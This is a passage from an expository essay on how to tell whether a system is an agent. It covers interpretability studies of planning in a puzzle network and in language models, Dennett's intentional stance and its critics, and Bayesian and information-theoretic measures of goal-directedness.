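Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network stores routes in groups of numbers that they call path channels, most of which stand for movement in a particular direction. The connections between these channels extend a route a square or so at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, so the connections contain part of a model of what a push does. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back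 along the route and erases it.

In one level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network thus represented a route it wasn't going to take, and that route was competing with the one it took. The same mechanism also worked beyond the 10 by 10 boards the network had trained on. When the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 by 40 level.

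It is less clear that the network scores its routes. Its training penalised every step, yet the activity in the channels doesn't record how long a route is. A shorter route generally wins because its two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. Still, a route wins partly because it reaches the target, so the result depends on where the route leads, though someone could object that a race isn't an evaluation. The network's routes also compete before any box has moved, whereas a river's channels compete only as water flows down them.

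The same work shows how a probe can mislead. The researchers tried to change the network's next action by altering its plan for the player's own movements. They succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases using the path channels, but in only 20.7 per cent using a probe. They concluded that earlier probes had relied partly on numbers that were only correlated with the plan.

### Rhymes in a language model

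A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it might choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it might choose it earlier and write towards it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, chooses the rhyme in advance.

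In the main example from *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), a model was given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme, as we would expect if the model had been writing towards a particular ending.

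This evidence came from a small number of examples in a model that outsiders couldn't examine. Lindsey and colleagues also estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later researchers therefore turned to models whose weights are public.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if its inner state for a future word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. Finding the future word inside the model isn't enough, because a probe could predict the later numbers of a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and that model wouldn't need a plan. In one of their examples, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family of models, suppressing the activity for the planned word made "an" less likely,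 and boosting it helped models that had got the article wrong. Only the models with 14 billion parameters or more consistently got the article right.

The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it up to about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before it didn't make that rhyme easier to reach, so there was little sign that the models had prepared for it.

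Maar and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 models. They took second lines written to fit a rhyme, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the middle of the line must have been leading towards that rhyme. When the researchers pushed the model towards a new rhyme before it wrote the line, the line led towards that rhyme nearly as well.

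The disagreement may depend partly on where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering the model's activations at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. This might only change which word the model represents as the end of that line. That would be closer to changing the weather forecast than to changing the commuter's prediction of a wet walk.

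Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the last word of a couplet's first line with the line break that follows it. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could tell which rhyme was coming. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though this is a rough figure because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The swap had almost no effect in the other 13 models, because they went on using the last word of the first line. A probe can therefore find information at the line break that the model isn't using. The other models may still plan, since they could look back at the old rhyme word and work out where the line should go as they write each new word, but a probe at the line break can't show that they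 do.

### How much is enough?

The test can show that a system's lookahead is real and not read in by an observer, but it sets no minimum for how many options the system must have or how far ahead it must look, so even the predicting thermostat passes. A richer model does provide better evidence. If a system responds correctly to all 100 combinations of two values, we are much less likely to have merely found a convenient way to label it than if we had checked only one combination.

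The size of the effect is also open to interpretation. An intervention that works 98.8 per cent of the time leaves little doubt, but one that works 40 per cent of the time might mean that the system plans only sometimes, or that the researchers found only part of the plan. It is also not always clear what counts as a separate part. Chalmers wanted each part of a computation to have its own place in the object, but a probe usually reads a weighted mixture of many numbers, which the system may also use for other things.

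The requirement that the same machinery work in new situations is also a matter of degree. In a model that Maar and colleagues examined, the components that carried information about a planned rhyme contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found separate mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming. If real lookahead had to work for every kind of problem, these models would fail, but so would many people. Someone who plans journeys well is looking ahead even if they are bad at chess.

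## Is an agent whatever is best predicted by its beliefs and goals?

Perhaps an agent needs no particular inner process, and it is enough that we can reliably predict what it will do from what it believes and wants. We predict people this way every day. If we know that a commuter hates getting wet and has heard that it will rain, we expect the commuter to take the bus, and we are usually right. We can do this without examining the commuter's brain, whereas researchers had to read and overwrite numbers inside a chess network to find lookahead in it.

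In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defends this view about belief. He uses the term *intentional system* for anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" when we attribute beliefs and goals to it, and he holds that every intentional system is a believer in the fullest sense. Because this method treats the thing as a rational agent, the view is easy to extend from belief to agency, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does.

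### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer. Suppose you leave a knight where the computer can take it, but taking it would let you capture a rook. You could predict whether the computer will take the knight in three ways, which Dennett calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, you predict the machine's reply by finding out its physical state and applying the laws of nature. You would have to trace the currents from the moment you enter your move until the reply appears. This would work in principle, but there are far too many currents for anyone to trace.

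From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine will work as its designers intended, and you follow its program. Suppose the program considers each of its moves and your best reply, and counts a knight as 3 and a rook as 5, as Shannon's did. Taking the knight is then worth 3 − 5 = −2. If a quiet move elsewhere is worth 0, the computer will leave the knight alone. You need to know the program to work this out, but not what the machine is made of.

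From the *intentional stance*, you also assume that the design is good. You treat the computer as wanting to win and knowing that taking the knight would lose it a rook. A rational player wouldn't take the knight, so you predict that the computer won't either. You don't need to know how it finds its moves.

These shortcuts carry risks. If a wire has come loose, the machine may not move, and you can foresee that only from the physical stance. If a programmer typed 2 instead of 5 as the value of a rook, the computer will score taking the knight as +1 and take it. You can predict this by reading the program, but you will get it wrong if you ask what a rational player would do. Dennett thought the intentional stance was worth the risk because the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance.

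He regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. At that time he also thought it made no difference whether we attributed "beliefs" to the computer or used a more cautious term, since the predictions would be the same. Ten years later he claimed that such systems are true believers.

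### What a system ought to believe and want

If we could attribute any beliefs and desires we liked, we could make anything look rational. Dennett therefore has a fundamental rule, which is to attribute the beliefs and desires that the system *ought* to have, given its situation. In practice this comes to something like the following:

- It believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
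- It wants basic things such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, along with whatever it believes to be the best means to them.
- It does what would be rational for something with those beliefs and desires.

In an example from 1971, a mouse sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. We can predict, without knowing anything about its brain or any training it has had, that it will go right.

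False beliefs need a special explanation. Someone may believe that there is a snake on a bar stool when there isn't, but only because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting close to the stool. If a man watched someone load a gun and later says he didn't know it was loaded, we expect a remarkable explanation. Without a requirement like this, we could explain away every failed prediction by adding another false belief.

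When we use something's beliefs and goals to predict what it will do, we predict an action, which many different movements could carry out. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If an experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, we expect the mouse to take a fifth step, whereas a mouse that had learned only a series of movements would jab its nose into the air.

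### Clams, lightning and a lectern

The intentional stance works on a surprising range of things. We can predict that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell closed until it believes the danger has passed, and that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. To protect an underground water pump, the electrician advised giving the lightning a better and more obvious path.

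Dennett admits that some of these attributions are metaphors and that others may be frauds. But he doesn't try to separate things that really have beliefs from things we only treat as if they do, because he thinks the task would be endless unless someone settled it by decree. He points out that the strategy works a little even with lightning.

Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals also seems to work on a lectern. We can say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If being predictable in this way is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

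Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. The pebble whose "scores" always favour whatever it is about to do doesn't count as an agent for the same reason.

The chip falling through its pegs fails too. Suppose we treat it as wanting to land in the middle slot of a board with ten rows. If its first three bounces all take it left, we should expect it to start going right. But it is still equally likely to go either way at each remaining peg, so it will reach the middle only 21 times in 128, about 16 per cent. If we say instead that it wants to reach the bottom, we will be right every time, but we could have predicted that just from knowing that chips fall.

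The river is more like the lightning. Someone who knew nothing about gravity could predict a river's course quite well by treating it as wanting to reach lower ground by the easiest way, and would correctly expect it to run into a ditch dug across its bank. But the rule that water takes the steepest way down gives the same predictions without any beliefs or desires. Saying that the river wants to reach the sea does give new predictions, but the Jordan shows that some of them are wrong. Treating the river as a rational agent therefore works better than treating the lectern as one, but it hardly makes the river's behaviour "voluminously" predictable.

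### The Martian and the stockbroker

One objection to excluding the lectern because of what we already know is that the same reasoning could exclude thermostats and people. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to ask what it believes, and a being that knew where every particle was and could calculate fast enough wouldn't need to ask what we believe. If agents are things we have to predict by their beliefs and goals, whether something is an agent seems to depend on how ignorant the predictor is.

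The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Dennett replies that such Martians could predict every event and still miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. The broker could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, or a different person could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. Martians who don't realise this have missed the pattern.

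Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether her caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, then tells the caller to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but it has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. It can't understand how the human got the answer from so little information.

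So the engineer may not need to treat the thermostat as a believer. On this view, we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the idea of a pattern more exact. A grid of 900 dots might have ten rows, each alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers, but a short rule could replace them. If nine dots are the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of the exceptions. Picking out one dot from 900 takes ten bits, so the list needs only about 90 bits, and the whole message is still much shorter than 900. As the number of wrong dots grows, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

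His best example is the mathematician John Conway's *Game of Life*, which is played out on a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, each square follows one rule, based on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the square stays as it is. If three are on, the square is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. Anyone who knows the rule and the current state of the grid can predict its future without error.

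A large enough arrangement of squares can work as a computer, and that computer can play chess. Dennett cites a calculation that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ squares. To predict its next chess move from the rule, we would have to follow trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew that it was playing chess could look for White's best move instead. This prediction might be wrong, because the chess program may be poor or a stray group of squares may break the machine. But it takes far less calculation, and that would be true even if a Martian preferred to calculate every square.

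This answers the complaint about ignorance fairly well, though it leaves open how large a saving something must offer to count as an agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and that we should ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information we have. The observer matters less in Dennett's account of patterns, where an observer's abilities and interests determine which patterns are worth using but not which ones exist.

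### A mild kind of realism

Dennett's patterns can conflict, however. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to Ella, and both predict her well but make some mistakes. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as an exception, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. The two accounts may do equally well over her lifetime, in which case Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

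For this reason Dennett's realism is mild. The philosopher Jerry Fodor is a stronger realist, who holds that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett thinks this may well turn out to be roughly true of people, but that it would be a separate discovery, and that we already know the pattern in their behaviour is real. The case of Ella shows less about agency than about belief, because she is an agent on either account, even though the question of exactly what she wanted may have no answer.

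Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much of a realist this makes Dennett, and proposes a stricter test. If a system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to compute our interpretation of the system. Putnam's way of finding a chooser in a pebble would presumably fail this test, because it needs a separate entry for every moment of the pebble's history.

Dennett's view also bears on whether an agent needs inner lookahead. He describes a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act as she does. Ruth's inner processes closely match Mary's, while Sally has quite a different program. In passages quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), Dennett says that we can predict the actions of all three equally well by attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to them. The commuter's double, which looks up every action in an enormous table, would then be as much a believer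 as the commuter, a result Block would regard as a refutation of Dennett's view.

Dennett thinks a system's internal workings matter too. In 1971 he compared talk of "messages" or "commands" in the brain to taking out a loan of intelligence, because such talk assumes something that understands them. A theory explains that understanding only when it replaces the inner reader with mechanisms that need no understanding. In *True Believers* he adds that a real system as versatile as a person must have some compact way of representing the world, because the number of cases it must handle grows so quickly. He would therefore expect to find something like lookahead inside a good chess player. For him, though, lookahead would explain why the intentional stance works on the player, whereas for Adlam and colleagues it is part of what being an agent requires.

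### What the thermostat lacks

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but doesn't want to count a thermostat as having beliefs and goals. We can say that the thermostat perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing a switch would make it so. Bennett asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and goals when a chemical or mechanical explanation goes deeper and can be more precise. We might answer that we often don't know the mechanical explanation, or that we are free to look at things however we please, but either answer would also allow us to attribute beliefs and goals to the thermostat.

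His own answer is that beliefs and desires can bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the *unity condition* and thinks we are entitled to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they do this.

Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We could say that it wants food and thinks there is some nearby, but one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement already cover every case. The animal in Bennett's account of goals gets food in whatever way will work, sometimes after smelling something and sometimes after hearing it, so neither the stimuli nor the movements are all of one kind. But in every episode the animal could do something to get food, or at least was in a situation very like one in which it could, and it did what would work in such a situation. We can then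 predict that it will go after a particular rabbit *somehow*, which we couldn't predict from any single rule about smells and muscles.

A richer range of behaviour also helps us recognise mistakes. If an animal snaps at a piece of bark blowing past, it may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may go for anything small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably mistook the bark for a fly. We can't test a thermostat this way because it has no other behaviour to look at.

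The unity condition excludes the river as well, since one rule about slopes covers all its changes of course. The bacterium probably fails too, because one rule about concentrations covers nearly all of its search for sugar. The commuter passes, and the commuter's double seems to pass too, because the condition concerns how varied a system's behavior is, not how the system produces it.

Dennett comes closest to replying in *True Believers*, where he imagines improving a thermostat. He agrees that the simple device has no idea of heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to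 use the device for anything except heating a room, and its inner states become more definitely about heat. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which the device begins to represent the world.

Bennett can accept all of this. He agrees that the matter is one of degree, but adds that some things can still fall below the scale. He also quotes Dennett as saying that if a much simpler mechanical explanation proves correct, it does count against an elaborate intentional one. This is close to the unity condition, so they disagree about little except whether to call the simplest device a believer. Bennett's version is more useful for telling agents from other causes, because it specifies something the animal has and the thermostat lacks. He would also like Dennett to drop the word "stance", which makes the view sound more like a matter of taste than it is.

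### Bad arithmetic

A different objection concerns people, who should be the easy cases. Stich points out that an ideally rational system would believe everything that followed from its beliefs and would never contradict itself, and nobody is like that. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Likewise, an astronaut may send a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window.

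These explanations are ordinary, but Stich argues that if a system's beliefs are by definition the ones it ought to have, we can't give these explanations, and psychologists who study errors of reasoning have nothing coherent to study. Desires raise the same problem. A man with a bad allergy to chocolate may want a chocolate bar, buy it and eat it, knowing that he will have painful hives for a week.

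Dennett sometimes argues that natural selection should favour creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats all similar foods as poisonous will be wrong about many of them, but it may live longer than one that investigates.

Dennett answers that perfect rationality is only our starting assumption. We lower it as we learn about a particular system, and we need only assume that the system will draw the conclusions that matter to what it is doing now. When someone's beliefs seem to contradict one another, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. In another passage that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that we learn a great deal from experience about how people go wrong, but insists that we add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality.

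Stich prefers this softer position but thinks the ideal no longer contributes anything to it. On his view, we measure other people against ourselves. We have all got sums wrong, so we understand the boy immediately, but when someone makes a mistake we can't imagine making, we are unsure what they believe. This seems truer to how people actually explain one another. It would be an odd criterion of agency, though, because a creature would count as less of an agent the less its mistakes resembled ours.

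Dennett's standard of rationality has the advantage of applying even to clams and Martians, provided we can say what they ought to believe. Stich doubts that we can. Should a frog believe that there is a fly to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue would put something tasty in its mouth? We can predict the tongue flick without choosing among these beliefs. A rough standard may therefore be enough for deciding whether something is an agent, even if we can't use it to work out exactly what the agent thinks.

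### Water that seeks the sea

John Searle thinks this view confuses having a mind with behaving as if one had a mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he distinguishes real intentionality, such as a belief's being about the weather, from *as-if* intentionality. We can describe water flowing downhill as trying to get to the bottom and cleverly finding the line of least resistance, but the water isn't trying to do anything. He argues that if a useful description were enough for having a mind, everything in the universe would have one.

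Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, replies that this is a version of an argument he made up and answered himself a dozen years earlier. He is referring to the discussion of the lectern in *True Believers*. The same answer applies to most of what we might say about the water, since saying that it is trying to do something adds little or nothing to our predictions.

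Searle would not accept any number of better predictions as a substitute for real intentionality, which is a state's really being about something. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (2011) holds that an unconscious state can have real intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, object that his only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would separate real intentionality from the imitation.

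Dennett illustrates the difficulty with a spider. Suppose scientists find one state in its nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is in the web, a second that seems to represent the best route to it, and a third that seems to represent the second-best route. For Searle, these states are about routes only if the spider is conscious, and consciousness is either present or absent. But Searle says he has no idea whether fleas or crabs are conscious, so the scientists couldn't tell whether they had discovered representations or were only using a metaphor. Dennett thinks there can be cases in between, which Searle's view doesn't allow.

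The test for lookahead could separate this spider from the river, because water has no state representing a second-best route that scientists could alter. Searle may be right that a spider without consciousness lacks something important, but we can learn that the spider is comparing routes without knowing what consciousness is or whether the spider has it.

### Puppets

One of Dennett's own examples may be a stronger objection. In a reply to an earlier criticism by Stich, he imagined discovering that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. He allowed that this discovery could upset our belief that they were believers and moral agents. Stich asks why it should, since a puppet that heads for campus and takes the bus when it rains is as easy to predict from its supposed beliefs and desires as any other commuter. If successful prediction were all that mattered, finding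 a receiver in the puppet's head would not change whether it was a believer or a moral agent.

Dennett could say that we were predicting a larger system, made up of the puppet and the Martian, and that this system really does have the beliefs and desires in question. That seems right, but our predictions at the bus stop would have been the same whether the beliefs belonged to the body in front of us or to someone on Mars. To find out which of them was acting, we would have to trace what was controlling the body's movements.

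## Can the odds that something is an agent be worked out from its behaviour?

Dennett's account leaves open how much treating something as an agent must improve our predictions before it counts as one. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues turned this question into a calculation. They imagine an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs and can describe it in two ways. A *device* description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An *agent* description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually does whatever would best achieve it. The observer works out how probable the behaviour would be under each description and compares the two with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

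P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The left-hand side is the probability that the system is an agent, given what it has done. M_g is the probability that an agent would have behaved this way, averaged over every goal on a list. M_d is the probability that a device would have behaved this way, averaged over every possible rule. The formula is this short because the observer initially treats the two kinds of description as equally likely.

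The test uses a small grid in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals for the triangle as an agent are to reach each of the four balloons. As a device, it reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are six kinds of cell (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations, or *contexts*. A rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, about 280 trillion.

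### Ten moves

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, and each is the only best move for reaching the red balloon. A flawless agent with that goal would be certain to make them, but real agents make mistakes. If ε is the chance of a mistake on each move, the chance of ten good moves in a row is (1 − ε)¹⁰. Orseau and colleagues treat every value of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, and the average then comes to 1/11. Red is one of four equally weighted goals, so it contributes

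1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023

The other three goals can only add to this, so M_g is at least 0.023.

M_d depends on the contexts in which the triangle moved. In a new context, its rule could produce any of the four moves, so the probability of the one it makes is 1/4. If all ten moves came in new contexts, M_d is 4⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000001, and the odds that the triangle is an agent are about 24,000 to one.

Suppose instead that the triangle made the same move ten times in the same context, such as going up with an empty cell ahead. The first move again has a probability of 1/4. But once the triangle has gone up, the observer has reason to expect it to do so again, and the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, and so on up to 10/13. The product of the ten probabilities is 6/1716, or about 0.0035. The odds in favour of an agent fall to 6.5 to one, which is a probability of 0.87.

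The triangle headed for the red balloon equally well both times, but the goal helped more to explain its behaviour in one case than in the other. "Reach the red balloon" covers going left in one corridor and up in the next, while an explanation that treats the triangle as a device needs a separate entry for each context. When the behaviour is all of one kind, a single entry covers it, so the goal has little advantage. Bennett's unity condition worked in much the same way, but here we can see how much each new context adds to that advantage.

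### The trials

Orseau and colleagues score each description as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the path. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 2.3 means one description is ten times as likely as the other.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
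| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The slow journey to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct journey to the magenta one. The odds in favour of agency are about 98,000 to one for the first and 940 to one for the second. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule would be unlikely to produce even a clumsy path to it. For the triangle that turned at walls, the rule "if there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the path so well that supposing the triangle wanted to avoid walls doesn't improve the prediction.

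For the random path, the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But treating every move as the roll of a four-sided die would have scored 138.6, which is better than both descriptions, so the device description was only the less bad of the two. A chip on a Galton board would probably get a similar result, since neither a goal nor a rule predicts its bounces. The chip is a device, but the calculation would give that answer mainly because it has no third option.

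Outside the grid, Orseau and colleagues discuss a few cases without calculating odds. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. They count AlphaGo's policy network as an agent because they find it simpler to describe by its goal. Since only behaviour counts, the commuter and the double with the enormous table must get the same odds. The calculation therefore measures how useful it is to treat something as an agent, and provides no evidence of lookahead.

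### What the odds depend on

The observer's initial belief matters most when the evidence is weak. Someone who initially believed that only one triangle in a thousand was an agent would still favour agency by about 24 to one after ten moves in new contexts, but would favour a device by about 150 to one after ten moves in the same context.

The range of agents that the observer considers can matter even more. For the triangle that changed balloons, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. This allowance lowered the agent score from 92.1 to 30.3, which changed the odds for the same path from about a trillion to one in favour of a device to about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The allowance is sensible, since people change their minds, but the observer has to think of it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides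 a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes agents that try to take as wide a range of paths as possible instead of maximising a reward. An observer who considered only the four balloons as possible goals might mistake one of these agents for a triangle moving at random.

For a more general version of the test, Orseau and colleagues suggest writing every device as a computer program and giving it a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But a program can contain a planner, which they call an *interpreter*, that takes a goal and works out the best moves. Any agent can therefore also be written as a device by adding the interpreter's length to its description. If an interpreter took 20 bits, the odds in favour of agency could never go much above a million to one, however long the observer watched. A realistic interpreter would be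 much longer, so the limit would be higher, but there would still be one.

They avoid this problem by also giving less weight to programs that take longer to run, which penalises a device that contains a planner. The agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, however, so now almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest changing the weight of a goal from 2^(−ℓ) to, for example, 2^(−2ℓ). For a ten-bit goal, this reduces the weight from about one in a thousand to one in a million. The change may be reasonable, but it alters the odds a thousandfold without any new evidence about the system.

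### Goals that fit any behaviour

A deeper difficulty is the one that the pebble raised: some goal fits whatever a system does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often act against their own interests. They divide a person's behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, by which they mean whatever turns the goal into actions, sensibly or otherwise. A commuter who takes the bus in the rain and walks on dry days could then be any of these:

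- a sensible person who wants to stay dry
- a perverse person who wants to get wet and always does the opposite of what would achieve it
- a person with no goals who follows a fixed rule
- a person whose only goal is to take the bus when it rains and walk when it doesn't

All four explanations fit every journey the commuter will ever make, so watching for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as we normally would, doesn't help either. Given the commuter's policy, a few lines of code are enough to construct the fixed rule or the made-to-measure goal, so these are among the simplest explanations available. The perverse person is about as simple as the sensible one, because the only difference is that the signs of the goal and the planner are both reversed. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since any explanation could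 be the shortest in a contrived one. Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

The person who follows a fixed rule is a device, and the one whose goal is made to fit the behaviour is an agent. If an observer allows every possible goal, a device can be redescribed as an agent with little loss of probability, so the odds can never favour the device by much. The trials avoided this because the list of goals contained only balloons. Suppose we add a fifth goal, which is to make the next move of the circle. All 25 moves of the circling triangle would be the best ones for this goal, so M_g would be at least 1/5 × 1/26, or about 0.008. The odds would change from hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device to about 500,000 to one in favour of an agent.

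This is cheating, because we chose the goal after seeing the path. An honest observer would choose the list of possible goals before seeing the path, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which goals should be on it.

Researchers have since tried to develop measures that require fewer of these choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with chance instead of with a rival rule. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese gives a probability of 0.8 that the mouse will go towards it. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese,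 or always runs away from it, scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

This avoids averaging over 280 trillion rules, but it no longer takes into account how well a simple rule predicts the behaviour, which is an important part of the comparison. An ordinary thermostat always makes the right choice between on and off, so it would also score 0.69 for each choice, even though a one-line rule predicts its behaviour as well as the goal does.

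Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is to result from choosing a goal at random and finding a nearly optimal way to pursue it with how likely the policy is to be chosen at random. The higher the ratio of the first probability to the second, the more goal-directed the policy is rated. One version uses only goals that reward a few situations. This should exclude most goals designed to fit a particular policy, since those reward the policy's move in every situation. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy kept the system in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often and could reach more states. This fits the idea that pursuing a goal often means going somewhere, but the clue would be a poor guide when the goal requires staying still,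 as when a cat waits at a mousehole.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

A rival programme examines the inside of the system instead of comparing predictions. It led to the two tests that Biehl and Virgo use, which check whether the system's beliefs are consistent and whether it acts on them optimally.

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) had developed the test for beliefs, using machines that learn but don't act. One of these machines only keeps a tally of each of its two possible inputs, which we can call heads and tails. Suppose both tallies start at 1. After three heads and one tail they stand at 4 and 2, and we can interpret this state as a belief about a coin of unknown bias, with 4/6 as the best estimate of its chance of landing heads. Each new toss changes the tallies exactly as probability theory requires the belief to change,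 so the interpretation is consistent.

Another interpretation is just as consistent. Someone could look only at the difference between the tallies and say that the machine is deciding which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that does so 25 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first coin by three and each tail divides them by three, so a lead of two heads means odds of nine to one. Nothing about the machine makes one interpretation correct and the other wrong. Both could also be false of the world, because the inputs might come from something other than a coin, such as a doorbell.

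Requiring consistency still rules out some interpretations. If a machine has finitely many states and every input could take it from any state to any other, its only consistent interpretations are trivial ones, in which its beliefs never change.

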